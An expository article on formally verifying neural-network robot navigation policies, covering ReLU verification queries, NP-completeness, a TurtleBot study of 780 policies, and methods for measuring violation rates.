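# Formal verification of deep-reinforcement-learning policies for robot navigation and manipulation

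## What it means to verify a robot's learned policy

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Programmers have long used it on software, and roboticists later applied it to conventionally designed controllers. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) surveys its more recent extension to robots that learn their behavior through training. Some of these robots run on small neural networks, for which a computer can check a whole region of possible sensor readings at once and find out whether any of them produces a wrong output. Determining whether that result predicts what a physical robot will do is a separate and harder problem.

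### Policies, lidar and ReLU networks

A robot's policy is the function that maps its current observation to its next action. Deep reinforcement learning (DRL) trains a neural network to act as the policy through trial and error. The network picks actions, usually in a simulator, a reward function scores the results, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to increase the expected total reward. A typical reward function for a wheeled robot adds points for progress toward a target and subtracts points for a collision. This training can make collisions rare in the situations the simulator generated, but it gives no assurance about other situations.

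A common test case is mapless navigation, in which a robot must drive to a target without a map, using only local readings. Most of these readings come from lidar, a sensor that measures the distance to the nearest surface along laser beams. The rest give the target's distance and direction relative to the robot. In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) trained such policies for a small wheeled robot, the TurtleBot 3. Each policy outputs one score each for moving forward, turning left and turning right, and the robot takes the action with the highest score.

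Each unit in such a network computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant, and passes the result z through an activation function. The activation function in this literature is usually the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs max(0, z). A ReLU is active when z is positive, in which case it outputs z; otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero. If the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network reduces to a linear formula that is valid for the inputs that produce those states. A ReLU network is therefore piecewise linear, which makes exact verification possible.

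### The verification query

A verification query combines a network N with a precondition P, which defines the inputs of interest, and a postcondition Q, which describes the undesired outputs. The verifier checks whether any input x satisfies both P(x) and Q(N(x)). If one does, the verifier returns SAT (for "satisfiable") and gives that input as a counterexample. If none does, it returns UNSAT, which means the network avoids the undesired outputs for every input that satisfies P, including the infinitely many that tests would not cover.

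The query negates the desired property, so SAT means the network can violate it. Amir and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network whose output should always stay below 7. Q becomes "the output is at least 7", and the input (0, 2), which yields 22, is a counterexample. Even specialists can get the negation wrong. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, define the postcondition as the set of unsafe outputs, but their navigation example uses the condition for the robot to turn, which is the safe outcome. Taken literally, that query would return SAT for a well-behaved policy.

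A verifier can also run out of time. At VNN-COMP, the annual competition for these tools, each problem instance has its own timeout, and an unresolved instance earns no points, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Amir and colleagues allowed each query 12 hours. A timeout does not show whether the policy is safe or unsafe, so it should be counted as neither.

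### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a policy with two inputs, the clearance in front of the robot (x1) and the clearance to its side (x2), both in meters. It has two output scores:

Forward = ReLU(2x1 + x2 − 1)

Turn = ReLU(x2 − x1)

The robot should never drive forward when an obstacle is close ahead and the side is free. So P restricts x1 to [0.135, 0.185] and x2 to [0.2, 1], and Q is Forward > Turn. The network is invented, but the bounds come from the TurtleBot. Its lidar sits at the center of its body, so it can't measure an obstacle as closer than 0.135 m. Amir and colleagues give 0.185 m as the minimum clearance for moving forward safely, and 0.2 m leaves room for any action.

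Interval arithmetic takes the least computation of any approach to the query. It carries a lower and an upper bound through each operation. Here 2x1 lies between 0.27 and 0.37, so the sum inside Forward lies between −0.53 and 0.37, and Forward itself lies in [0, 0.37]. Turn lies in [0.015, 0.865]. Because these ranges overlap, they don't settle the query. They allow Forward to be 0.37 while Turn is 0.015. That combination cannot occur, because Forward reaches 0.37 only when x2 is 1 and Turn falls to 0.015 only when x2 is 0.2. The intervals include it because interval arithmetic bounds each score separately, without accounting for their shared dependence on x2.

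Splitting on Forward's ReLU recovers it. (Turn's ReLU needs no split, because its sum never drops below 0.015.) Suppose Forward's ReLU is active. Then

Forward − Turn = (2x1 + x2 − 1) − (x2 − x1) = 3x1 − 1.

If the ReLU is active, the side clearance cancels, and since x1 is at most 0.185, Forward minus Turn is at most −0.445. If the ReLU is inactive, Forward is 0 and Turn is at least 0.015. Turn has the higher score in both cases, so the answer is UNSAT.

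Widening the front clearance to [0.135, 0.4] admits inputs with x1 above one third, where the difference 3x1 − 1 is positive. The verifier then returns SAT, possibly with the input (0.4, 0.5), where Forward scores 0.3 and Turn scores 0.1. The policy is not necessarily at fault, since driving forward with 40 cm free ahead may be quite sensible. In that case, widening P has made the requirement stricter than the robot needs, and the verifier cannot detect this.

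The strict inequality in Q can also cause a query to miss unsafe behavior when the scores tie. At x1 = 0.185 and x2 = 0.1, just outside P, both scores are zero. Forward does not exceed Turn, so a query about that point would return UNSAT. But if the control software breaks ties by choosing the first action on its list, and Forward is listed first, the robot would drive into the obstacle.

### Complete and incomplete verifiers

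A complete verifier, given enough time, answers every query correctly with SAT or UNSAT. An incomplete one, such as plain interval arithmetic, computes an outer approximation of the possible outputs. If the approximation does not overlap Q, the property holds; if it overlaps Q only in part, the query remains undecided. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, point out that the distinction is less sharp in practice, since a complete verifier with a time limit also leaves queries undecided, although it can answer more of them if given more time.

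Complete verification can take a lot of computation because a network with n ReLUs has up to 2^n combinations of active and inactive states. Each TurtleBot policy has 32 ReLUs, which allows about 4.3 billion combinations. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) addresses this problem with a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that combines logical case analysis with a procedure for arithmetic. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes the naive version, in which the solver treats each ReLU as an either/or and may have to run the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities, once per combination. Reluplex instead starts from tentative values that may violate some of the ReLU constraints, repairs them one after another, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only when repair is not enough. It proved several properties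 on 45 prototype networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with 300 ReLUs. Those networks were about ten times larger than any that earlier methods had handled.

Mixed-integer programming gets to the same answers by way of optimization software. Tjeng and colleagues give each undecided ReLU a variable a that must equal 0 (inactive) or 1 (active). If the ReLU's input z lies between l and u, its output y must satisfy

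y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

Setting a to 0 forces y = 0, and setting it to 1 forces y = z. Many ReLUs don't need this variable because bounds on z show that they are always active or always inactive over the region, as with Turn in the example. This is largely why Tjeng and colleagues could verify image classifiers with more than 100,000 ReLUs.

If a may take any value between 0 and 1, the problem becomes an ordinary linear program, which is quick to solve but no longer exact. In the toy network, at the input (0.185, 0.2), setting a to one ninth lets Forward rise from its true value of zero to 0.041, above Turn's 0.015. The relaxed problem therefore shows only that Forward − Turn is at most 0.026. This bound is much tighter than the 0.355 that intervals give, but the true maximum is −0.015, and a positive bound can't prove that Forward stays below Turn.

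Most leading tools now combine relaxations of this kind with branch-and-bound. The verifier bounds the outputs over the whole region. If the bounds exclude Q, it discards the region, and if it finds a counterexample, it stops. Otherwise it splits the problem and bounds each part again. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes splitting the problem by dividing the input region or by fixing an undecided ReLU as active or inactive. For the toy query, one cut at x2 = 0.6 is enough, even with plain intervals. Below the cut, Forward is always zero and Turn is at least 0.015; above it, Forward is at most 0.37 and Turn is at least 0.415. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) explains that the original query is SAT if and only if at least one sub-problem is SAT, so an UNSAT answer requires every sub-problem to be UNSAT. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network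 Verification* (2017) showed that Reluplex is a special case of branch-and-bound.

α,β-CROWN, the winner at VNN-COMP in 2026, runs this scheme on graphics processors. The competition's largest image classifier had 138 million parameters. A TurtleBot policy has fewer than 500, and size is a good part of the reason why exact answers are practical for robots of this kind.

### Why the worst case stays bad

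Better engineering is unlikely to remove the exponential worst case, because the problem is NP-complete. A proposed solution to such a problem can be checked quickly, but no known algorithm finds one efficiently in every instance. Katz and colleagues announced the NP-completeness result in 2017. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) agreed with the conclusion but found and repaired gaps in both halves of the proof.

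One half of the NP-completeness proof must show that every SAT answer has short evidence. Katz and colleagues used the counterexample itself as evidence, but did not show that one with a manageable number of digits always exists. Sälzer and Lange instead use the list of ReLU states. Fixing those states leaves a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time.

The other half of the proof must show that the problem is at least as hard as 3SAT, a known hard problem. 3SAT is the task of assigning true or false to variables so that every clause in a list of three-term clauses holds. The proof rewrites it as a query about a network, in which inputs stand for the variables, small sub-networks compute the clauses, and the output condition is met only if every clause holds. Network inputs are real numbers, so a further sub-network must restrict them to 0 and 1, which represent false and true.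 The original sub-network did not exclude values such as 0.5. Its replacement computes |x − ½| − ½, which is zero only at 0 and 1.

*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022), an expanded version of their earlier paper, shows that reachability is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. It also shows that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed cap. Small robot policies are closer to this easier case, although the running time still includes a factor of 2^n, where n is the cap.

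Anyone can check a SAT answer by running the network on the returned input, but trusting an UNSAT answer means trusting the verifier. VNN-COMP's rules therefore require a tool that reports a violation to produce a working counterexample when other tools disagree. A wrong answer loses 150 points, while a right one earns 10. Rounding complicates even the counterexample check, because many verifiers reason about exact real numbers while networks run in finite precision. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a counterexample extremely close to the boundary may or may not hold depending on the numerical details of execution.

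### Three claims that are easy to confuse

In the narrowest sense, a robot's policy is "verified" if the network's output is proven correct for every input in a stated region. The toy proof establishes this kind of single-step property, which is a requirement on one decision with no model of what happens next. Complete verifiers can prove or disprove such properties, and incomplete ones can prove them when their bounds are tight enough. For example, *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) bounds a navigation policy's outputs when its observations carry a limited error. It uses lightweight networks because the bounding method accumulates error as networks grow. When a property fails, some studies also measure the violation rate, the share of the region on which the policy breaks the property, because one counterexample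 doesn't show how common such inputs are.

A policy can pass every single-step check and still fail over time. The toy robot turns away whenever an obstacle is near, as required, but the proof does not rule out that it turns back at the next step and keeps alternating forever. Proving that the modeled robot stays safe over time requires closed-loop verification, which adds models of the robot and its sensors and covers whole trajectories. This is usually done by reachability analysis, which computes a set containing every state the system could enter. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition for closed-loop tools with 12 benchmarks. In one of them, a neural network controls a car's acceleration while the car in front suddenly slows. Both cars start from stated ranges of position and speed, differential equations describe their motion, and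 the tools must prove that the gap stays above a safe distance for five seconds. Some queries in the TurtleBot study fall between single-step and closed-loop verification because they chain several decisions together, with simple rules for how the lidar readings shift when the robot turns on the spot.

The term "reachability" can be confusing because it does not always involve a trajectory. Sälzer and Lange use it for the question of whether a single pass through a network can produce a given output, and the 2026 navigation paper uses it in its title for bounds on a policy's outputs.

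A proof covers only what its model contains, so it cannot establish on its own that the physical robot stays safe. Marzari and colleagues count model mismatch and disturbances among the field's open problems, and leave open whether a guarantee should apply to the policy, to the closed loop or to a whole set of possible environments. The toy network illustrates a mismatch. Suppose a low box stands 0.18 m ahead, beneath the plane of the laser, and the lidar reports 0.8 m in front and 0.5 m to the side. Forward then scores 1.1 and Turn scores 0, so the robot drives into the box. The proof remains correct because the reading 0.8 was never in P. Evidence about such failures comes from hardware trials and from statistical tests, which estimate how often a system fails over many runs. Both only sample situations, while a proof covers every case in a region, but a trial on the real robot includes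 the friction, delays and sensor faults that a model may leave out.

A verifier's counterexample may be a situation the robot can never encounter. A precondition that bounds each lidar beam separately may admit combinations of readings that no real room produces, and a SAT answer that relies on such a combination describes a mistake the robot will never make. Amir and colleagues therefore took policies that had failed verification and ran them on a physical TurtleBot to see whether the unwanted behavior appeared there too.

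## Exact checks of 780 navigation policies and the choice among them

Those hardware runs were the last step in a larger effort to choose among policies. Amir and colleagues had trained 780 policies for the TurtleBot, and each had reached its target in at least 96% of attempts during training, so success rate alone gave no good reason to prefer one over another. The researchers then checked every policy against six verification queries, and two policies passed all six.

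### The robot and its policies

The TurtleBot in this study takes seven lidar readings, 30° apart, which cover the half-circle in front of it out to one meter. These readings and the target's direction and distance are the policy network's nine inputs. The network has two hidden layers of 16 ReLUs each and three output scores, for a total of 483 weights and biases. At each step, the robot either moves forward 5 cm or turns 30° on the spot.

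The reward at step t was

R = 3(d₍t−1₎ − d₍t₎) − 0.001,

where d is the distance to the target. Reaching the target added 1 and hitting an obstacle subtracted 1. Turning on the spot brings the robot no closer, so 100 steps of it would cost a tenth of a point, or a tenth of the penalty for a collision.

Amir and colleagues used three training algorithms. DDQN (double deep Q-network) trains the network to estimate how much reward will follow each action. Reinforce adjusts the policy directly, making actions followed by high reward more likely. PPO (proximal policy optimization) also adjusts the policy directly, but it uses a second network to estimate future reward and limits how much each update can change the policy. For each algorithm, they used 52 random seeds and kept five policies per seed, which differed in how long they had trained. The 780 policies therefore come from 156 training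 runs, and policies from the same run may well share flaws.

### The collision queries

A robot that turns on the spot can only hit something by moving forward, so all three collision queries look for a wrong choice of Forward. Number the lidar readings l1 to l7 from left to right, so that l4 points straight ahead. The forward-collision query has the precondition

0.135 ≤ l4 ≤ 0.185

0.2 ≤ l1, l2, l3, l5, l6, l7 ≤ 1,

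plus a lower bound on the target's distance, which means the robot has not yet arrived. The postcondition is

Forward ≥ Left + m and Forward ≥ Right + m,

where m is a margin that turns out to matter a good deal. These are the bounds from the toy example, and 0.185 m is the lidar's shortest reading plus one 5 cm step. The left-collision and right-collision queries put the short reading at l3 or l5 instead. They describe an obstacle slightly to one side, which the robot's body would still hit.

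Amir and colleagues justify bounding each reading separately by noting that a robot without a map may meet any arrangement of obstacles. Separate bounds are reasonable for seven beams 30° apart, because a few thin poles could produce almost any set of readings.

### Loops and sliding windows

The other three queries concern progress toward the target. A query can't describe a whole route without a map, so Amir and colleagues required only that the robot not turn on the spot forever. In one simulation they show, the robot alternates between right and left turns and never leaves the spot. In an almost identical scene with an extra obstacle 30° to its left, it reaches the target because the obstacle changes the network's input.

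To find such a loop, the verifier has to consider several decisions in a row, and the readings at each step must fit those at the step before. Otherwise, walls could appear and vanish between steps, and the verifier would return loops that no real scene could cause. Amir and colleagues connected the readings with a "sliding window", using a sensor layout in which the angle between neighboring beams equals the robot's turning angle. After a 30° turn, each beam except one points exactly where its neighbor pointed before, so six of the seven readings carry over.

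Suppose the robot starts with the readings (l1, …, l7) and turns left. Its next readings are (l0, l1, …, l6), where l0 is the new one. If it then turns right, it is back at (l1, …, l7). The alternating-loop query therefore runs two copies of the network on overlapping inputs:

N(l1, …, l7, θ, d) gives Left the highest score

N(l0, …, l6, θ′, d) gives Right the highest score.

The 30° turn changes the target's direction from θ to θ′ but not its distance d. If the verifier finds values that satisfy both lines, the loop never ends, because the policy is deterministic and the robot has returned to its starting inputs.

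The other two loop queries, for a left cycle and a right cycle, cover a robot that keeps turning the same way. Twelve turns of 30° make a full circle, so each query needs 12 copies of the network, with 384 ReLUs in total. The circle contains only 12 beam directions, so 12 lidar readings describe the entire scene, and each copy receives a window of seven. All the loop queries exclude scenes in which obstacles block every direction, because turning is not a fault when the robot has nowhere to go.

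The window works only for turns. A forward step changes every reading by an amount that depends on the shape of the surroundings, and seven distances don't determine that shape. A robot that circles a pillar forever, with some forward steps in each lap, would pass all three loop queries.

### What the verifier found

Amir and colleagues ran 4,680 queries, six for each of the 780 policies, on Marabou, an open-source verifier that began as a new implementation of Reluplex. Each query had 2 GB of memory and a 12-hour time limit. Collision queries usually finished within seconds and alternating-loop queries within minutes, while full-cycle queries tended to take a few hours. Only full-cycle queries reached the time limit, about 29% of them and 9.6% of all queries.

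Anyone repeating the exercise today would have better tools. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of the solver that can produce a certificate for an UNSAT answer. A separate program then checks this proof, so users need not trust the solver's search, though the option works with only some of the tool's features. In the benchmarks that Marzari and colleagues compiled for their 2026 survey, tools based on bound propagation outpaced exact solvers on reinforcement-learning policies as the number of queries grew. They recommend such tools for checks that must run many times, which would include sorting through hundreds of candidate policies.

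Of the 780 policies, 752 violated at least one collision property, and 778 violated at least one of the six properties. The results differed by training algorithm:

| Result | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies with at least one collision violation, of 260 | 260 | 256 | 236 |
| Collision queries that returned SAT, of 780 | 765 | 761 | 600 |
| Policies with an alternating loop, of 260 | 260 | 145 | 214 |
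| Full-cycle queries that returned SAT, of those decided | 112 of 250 | 125 of 407 | 56 of 452 |
| Cases in which a policy lost a property during training | 21 | 10 | 1 |

These counts do not contradict the 96% success rates, because those rates describe only the situations the simulator generated, while one bad input is enough for a SAT answer.

Only 28 policies had no collision violation, 24 from PPO and four from Reinforce. The loop queries eliminated all but two of them, both from PPO. However, more PPO policies than Reinforce policies could fall into an alternating loop. Nearly all of the Reinforce policies' full cycles went to the right.

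There are two reasons to be cautious about these comparisons. The table shows that more than half of DDQN's full-cycle queries went undecided, and the margin m differed between algorithms.

For the last row of the table, Amir and colleagues looked for families in which a shorter-trained policy satisfied a full-cycle property and a longer-trained one violated it. They say the policy "forgot" the property. They found 21 such cases with DDQN and one with PPO, which is consistent with PPO's limit on the size of each update. There may be more cases among the undecided queries. More training can therefore undo a good property while the success rate stays high, so a proof about one saved version of a policy does not establish the property for the next.

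### Comparison with gradient attacks

Like a verifier, a gradient attack can search for bad inputs. It starts from some input in the region, computes which small change would most increase the unwanted score, makes that change, and repeats. It is fast and works on very large networks, but it can stall at an input from which no small change helps, so failing to find a bad input does not prove that none exists.

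On the 2,340 collision queries, the gradient attack found 1,421 violations and Marabou found 2,126, so the attack missed a third of them. That fraction understates the problem for choosing a policy. The attack found no violation on 919 queries, and Marabou found one on 705 of those, so treating a failed attack as a sign of safety would have been wrong about three times in four.

A stronger attack would presumably have narrowed the gap, but there is little reason to use one on networks this small, because solving a collision query exactly usually takes only seconds.

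### Filtering, then ranking by "bravery"

Amir and colleagues chose among the policies in two stages, using the six queries as a filter. The collision and loop queries complement each other because a policy that never moved forward would pass every collision query but would have to turn forever, which the loop queries are meant to detect.

A policy can pass the filter and still be too cautious to be useful. If it turns away from every distant obstacle, it takes long detours and may never reach a target close to a wall. The second stage therefore measured what the researchers call bravery by searching for the shortest distance to an obstacle at which the policy could still output Forward. They limited the lidar readings to cases where moving forward was safe, then ran the verifier with different bounds on the central reading. The search covered distances from 0.18 m to 1 m in steps of 0.01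 m, and a binary search can find the shortest one in about seven queries.

For one survivor this distance was 0.42 m and for the other 0.88 m. The second policy won't move forward unless the way ahead is clear for nearly the whole range of the lidar, so the first is the better choice if short routes matter. However, the score somewhat overstates how readily a policy moves toward obstacles. A SAT answer at 0.42 m means that the policy moves forward for at least one combination of the other inputs, and it may turn away for most of them.

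Choosing a policy by proof has an advantage over choosing by test results. If someone tests 780 policies and picks the one with the best score, part of that score is probably luck, and the policy will tend to do worse when tested again. A proof about a policy is equally valid whether the policy was picked from 780 candidates or was the only one trained.

The filter does not rank the 778 policies that fail, so it loses significant information. Researchers try to recover this information by studying the violation rate.

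### What a pass proves

A policy that passes all six queries may still choose unwanted actions, mainly because Amir and colleagues counted a violation only if the unwanted action outscored the others by at least a margin m. They set m separately for each training algorithm at the 75th percentile of observed score gaps, which was 4.821 for PPO. In the loop queries they divided m by the number of steps, so each turn by a PPO policy needed a lead of about 2.41 to count in an alternating loop and about 0.40 in a full cycle.

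The margin makes a SAT answer more convincing. If Forward wins by a wide gap, a small error in a lidar reading is less likely to reverse the decision, so the fault is more likely to appear on a real robot. The margin also makes 752 a minimum for the number of policies with a collision violation, since setting m to zero could raise that number but not lower it.

The margin weakens an UNSAT answer, which shows only that Forward never leads by 4.821 or more anywhere in the region. Forward could still lead by 4, and since the robot takes the action with the highest score, it would then drive into the obstacle. PPO training commonly converts scores into probabilities with the softmax function, under which a lead of 4 makes an action about 55 times as probable as the runner-up. A policy that strongly favored a collision could therefore pass the check. If m is the 75th percentile of the observed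 gaps, then three quarters of those gaps were smaller than m, so leads below the margin are normal.

The two surviving policies have no decisive violation, but the published results do not establish that they have no violation at all. Amir and colleagues have released their code and benchmarks, and a collision query with m set to zero should settle the question in seconds.

The margin also complicates the comparison between algorithms. DDQN's scores estimate future reward, while PPO's express a preference among actions, so the two are on different scales and need separate margins. Some of the difference in violation counts may therefore come from how strict each margin was.

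The preconditions also leave gaps. The forward-collision query requires all six other readings to be at least 0.2 m. A robot might be in a corner, with obstacles close ahead and on its left and open space on its right. Choosing Forward would be a plain mistake, since the robot has a safe option. None of the three collision queries covers this case, because two readings are short.

Even a flat wall can fall outside the query's bounds. If the robot faces a wall squarely at 0.15 m, the beams 30° to either side meet it at 0.15/cos 30°, or 0.173 m, which is below the 0.2 m minimum. The neighboring readings reach 0.2 m only when the wall is at least 0.173 m away, so the forward-collision query covers a wall met head-on for about 1.2 cm of the 5 cm range in which a forward step is dangerous. It covers narrow obstacles, such as table legs, for the full 5 cm. A larger set of queries, each taking a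 few seconds, could fill these gaps, but the two surviving policies have not passed such a set. No set of single-step queries could show how often a policy brings the robot next to an obstacle.

### The physical tests

Amir and colleagues filmed the runs on the real TurtleBot. With the policies that had failed verification, the robot collided with obstacles it could have avoided and got stuck turning on the spot, as the counterexamples had predicted.

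This is good evidence that the violations are not artifacts of the query, since a counterexample computed from 483 numbers led to a visible fault on a robot with imperfect sensors and wheels. That outcome was far from certain for the loops, because the argument that they never end requires the robot to return to exactly the same readings, and a real robot never quite does.

The tests provide much less evidence about the two policies that passed. Amir and colleagues give no number of trials or collision rate for them, either alone or alongside policies that failed, so it is unknown whether the filter made the robot safer in practice. All 780 policies had high success rates, and if the violations lie in rare situations, a policy that passed and one that failed might collide about equally often in an ordinary room. The lidar's blind spots and the thin 5 cm margin add to the uncertainty. Running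 both groups of policies through the same courses many times would settle the question.

### Choosing by agreement

All of this depends on someone writing down the right properties. *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning* (Amir, Maayan and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to choose among networks without any. It rests on a conjecture, named the Karenina hypothesis after the opening of Tolstoy's novel, that networks that handle unfamiliar inputs well will make similar decisions, while the others will each make different mistakes. If so, good networks can be chosen by keeping those that agree with one another.

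For two networks N1 and N2 and an input region, the method computes the largest disagreement anywhere in the region,

D(N1, N2) = max over x of |N1(x) − N2(x)|.

A verifier can find this by binary search. The researchers join the two networks into one that feeds the same input to both, then check whether any input makes the outputs differ by at least α. They raise α if the answer is SAT and lower it if the answer is UNSAT. Each network's disagreement score is its average D against all the others. The researchers discard the highest-scoring quarter of the networks, recompute the averages for the rest, and repeat until the remaining scores are nearly equal.

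The tests used 16 networks per task, all of which performed well under training conditions. In Cartpole, a network moves a cart to keep a hinged pole upright, and the new conditions put the cart on a much longer track. In Mountain Car, it drives a car out of a valley, here from a harder start to a more distant goal. The third task, Aurora, controls the rate at which a computer sends data over the internet. In each case the method removed every network that did badly under the new conditions. How impressive that is depends on how many bad ones there were, which the last column takes into account:

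| Task | Good networks among the 16 | Networks kept | Chance that a random pick of that size is all good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 5 | 3 | 1.8% |
| Mountain Car | 12 | 5 | 18% |
| Aurora | 7 | 3 | 6.3% |

The Cartpole result would be hard to get by chance, but the Mountain Car result would be much easier to get that way. The method also discards good networks (seven of the 12 in Mountain Car), but that hardly matters to someone who needs only one.

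Exact verification takes a great deal of computation. In *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains*, Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2024) report 48,000 queries for Cartpole alone, or 400 for each of the 120 pairs. They also tried substitutes that need less computation. With gradient attacks in place of the verifier, the method kept at least one bad network in both Cartpole and Mountain Car under all three rules for discarding networks. Random sampling, with 1,000 inputs per task, kept bad networks in Mountain Car and Aurora. In Cartpole, however, sampling with the standard rule kept the same three networks as the 48,000 queries had. The case for exact verification is therefore weaker here than in the TurtleBot study, where the purpose was to find individual violations and a missed one made a policy look safe.

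Agreement gives no guarantee either, as Amir and colleagues acknowledge. Networks trained on the same data can share a weakness and agree on the wrong action. *Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection* (2022) instead uses verification to choose networks that seldom make the same mistake, so that the group can outvote a member that errs.

For navigation, the more serious difficulty is that the method assumes a single correct solution. When an obstacle stands directly ahead with open space on both sides, one good policy may turn left and another right. Their scores would differ widely on an input that both handle safely, and the method would penalize both policies for the difference.

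## Measuring how much of the input space is unsafe

A verifier returns the same SAT answer for a policy that errs on one freak combination of readings as for a policy that errs on half of them. In the TurtleBot study, 778 of the 780 policies failed at least one query, and counting failed queries would sort them into only six groups. In 2021, Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli, in *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed the violation rate as a finer measure:

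violation rate = (volume of the inputs in P that lead to Q) / (volume of P).

In the toy network, the violation rate distinguishes two cases that both return SAT. With the front clearance widened to [0.135, 0.4], the query returns SAT, and the violating inputs are those with x1 above one third and x2 above 1 − 2x1. They cover an area of 0.049 out of 0.212, a violation rate of 23%. If the range of x1 stops at 0.34 instead, the query still returns SAT, but the violation rate is 2.7%.

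### Cutting the region into boxes

Corsi and colleagues built a tool, ProVe, that uses branch-and-bound with interval arithmetic to measure the fraction of the input space that is unsafe. It keeps searching after it finds a counterexample. It marks a box of inputs safe if the bounds show that the policy never picks the unwanted action there, and unsafe if they show that the policy always does. Otherwise it cuts the box in two and checks each half.

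In the toy network, when x1 is in [0.37, 0.4] and x2 is in [0.6, 0.7], Forward lies in [0.34, 0.5] and Turn in [0.2, 0.33], so the whole box is unsafe. Boxes that straddle the line x1 = 1/3 need more cuts, but some of the smaller boxes will always straddle it too. ProVe therefore stops at a set precision, which Corsi and colleagues matched to the precision of the robot's lidar. The number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of rounds of cuts, but the boxes are independent, so a graphics processor can work on many of them at once.

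The ProVe experiments used a robot arm and a TurtleBot3 that drives at constant speed and chooses only whether to turn. The TurtleBot's network receives 11 lidar readings and the target's direction. One property requires the robot to go straight when the target is ahead and no obstacle is near, and two others forbid turning toward a close obstacle on the left or right.

The violation rate was low at the start of training, which Corsi and colleagues attribute to policies that had not yet learned to go anywhere. It was lowest as the policies learned the task, then became unstable, and policies with equal success rates had very different violation rates. Late in training it rose overall, as the robot learned shorter and riskier paths. A low violation rate therefore doesn't show that a policy is useful, and the last version saved may not be the safest.

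Larger networks can also have higher violation rates. In *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) compared successful navigation policies of different sizes. The average violation rate rose from 1.7% for two hidden layers of 32 units to 4.6% for six layers of 256. Each average covers four policies, and the results vary a good deal, but they give a reason to prefer small networks besides their being easier to verify.

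### Why exact counting is hard

In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) treat the measurement as counting how many inputs on a fine grid violate the property. Their exact method uses a verifier to check whether any input in a region violates the property and whether any satisfies it. If no input violates it, the region adds nothing to the count. If no input satisfies it, the whole region counts. Otherwise the method halves the region and repeats both checks on each half.

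Counting violating inputs is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. The proof reuses the translation of 3SAT into a network. Each true-or-false assignment that satisfies the formula corresponds to exactly one violating input, so the two counts are equal. For the single clause "a or b or c", the count is seven, because only one of the eight assignments makes all three terms false. With many overlapping clauses, no known method counts the satisfying assignments efficiently in every case, and a fast way to count violating inputs would provide one.

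The proof assumes that every input is 0 or 1. Single points have no volume in a continuous region, so extending the proof to volumes takes one more step. The network can first round each input to 0 or 1 with a steep ramp. Each assignment of 0s and 1s then gets an equal share of the volume, except for the inputs that fall on the ramp's slope, whose volume can be made as small as necessary.

Exact counting is slow even on very small networks. The exact counter took between three and four hours on a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units, and it had not finished after 24 hours on one with five inputs.

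Marzari and colleagues therefore also built CountingProVe, which estimates the count from one small piece of the region. It samples some violating inputs, cuts the region so that about half of them fall on each side, keeps one side at random, and repeats. After s cuts, the remaining piece should hold about one violation in 2^s, and it is small enough to count exactly. The estimate is

2^(s−β) × (violation rate in the piece) × (the piece's share of the volume).

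Uneven cuts do not bias the result, because every violating input has the same chance, 1 in 2^s, of remaining after the random choices. The factor 2^(−β) lowers the estimate so that a single run exceeds the true rate with probability below 2^(−β). Taking the lowest of t runs reduces this bound to 2^(−βt), which is 2^(−7), or 0.8%, for β = 0.02 and t = 350. Counting safe inputs in the same way gives an upper limit on the rate. For one of the five-input networks that the exact counter could not solve, CountingProVe bounded the rate between 48.6% and 52.2% in about two hours.

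### ε-ProVe, step by step

The percentage of inputs that are unsafe does not show where those inputs are. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with ε-ProVe, which returns a list of boxes in the input space. ε-ProVe subdivides the space as ProVe does, but uses sampling instead of interval arithmetic.

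ε-ProVe first adds an output y* to the network that is negative when the policy violates the property. For the toy network, y* would be Turn − Forward. It then draws n random inputs from a box, runs the network on each, and takes the lowest and highest values of y* as estimated bounds. If the lowest value is zero or more, it accepts the box as safe. If the highest is negative, it records the box as unsafe. If the samples are mixed, it splits the box, preferably where a cut best separates safe samples from unsafe ones. It leaves out any box still mixed at the precision limit, so it usually underestimates the safe area.

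Sampled bounds can miss a violation, and the guarantee limits how much they miss. Suppose that less than a fraction R of a box is safe. Each random input is then safe with probability below R, and all n are safe with probability below R^n. For all m accepted boxes to be at least R safe with confidence α, the number of samples per box must satisfy

n ≥ log(1 − α^(1/m)) / log R.

For R = 99.5%, α = 99.9% and m = 10,000 boxes, this gives 3,216 samples per box, little more than twice the 1,379 needed for a single box. Strictly, m should include boxes that the method tests and then splits, since each test is another chance to accept a bad box. That makes little difference in practice, because Marzari and colleagues drew 3,500 samples per box, enough for over 40,000 tests.

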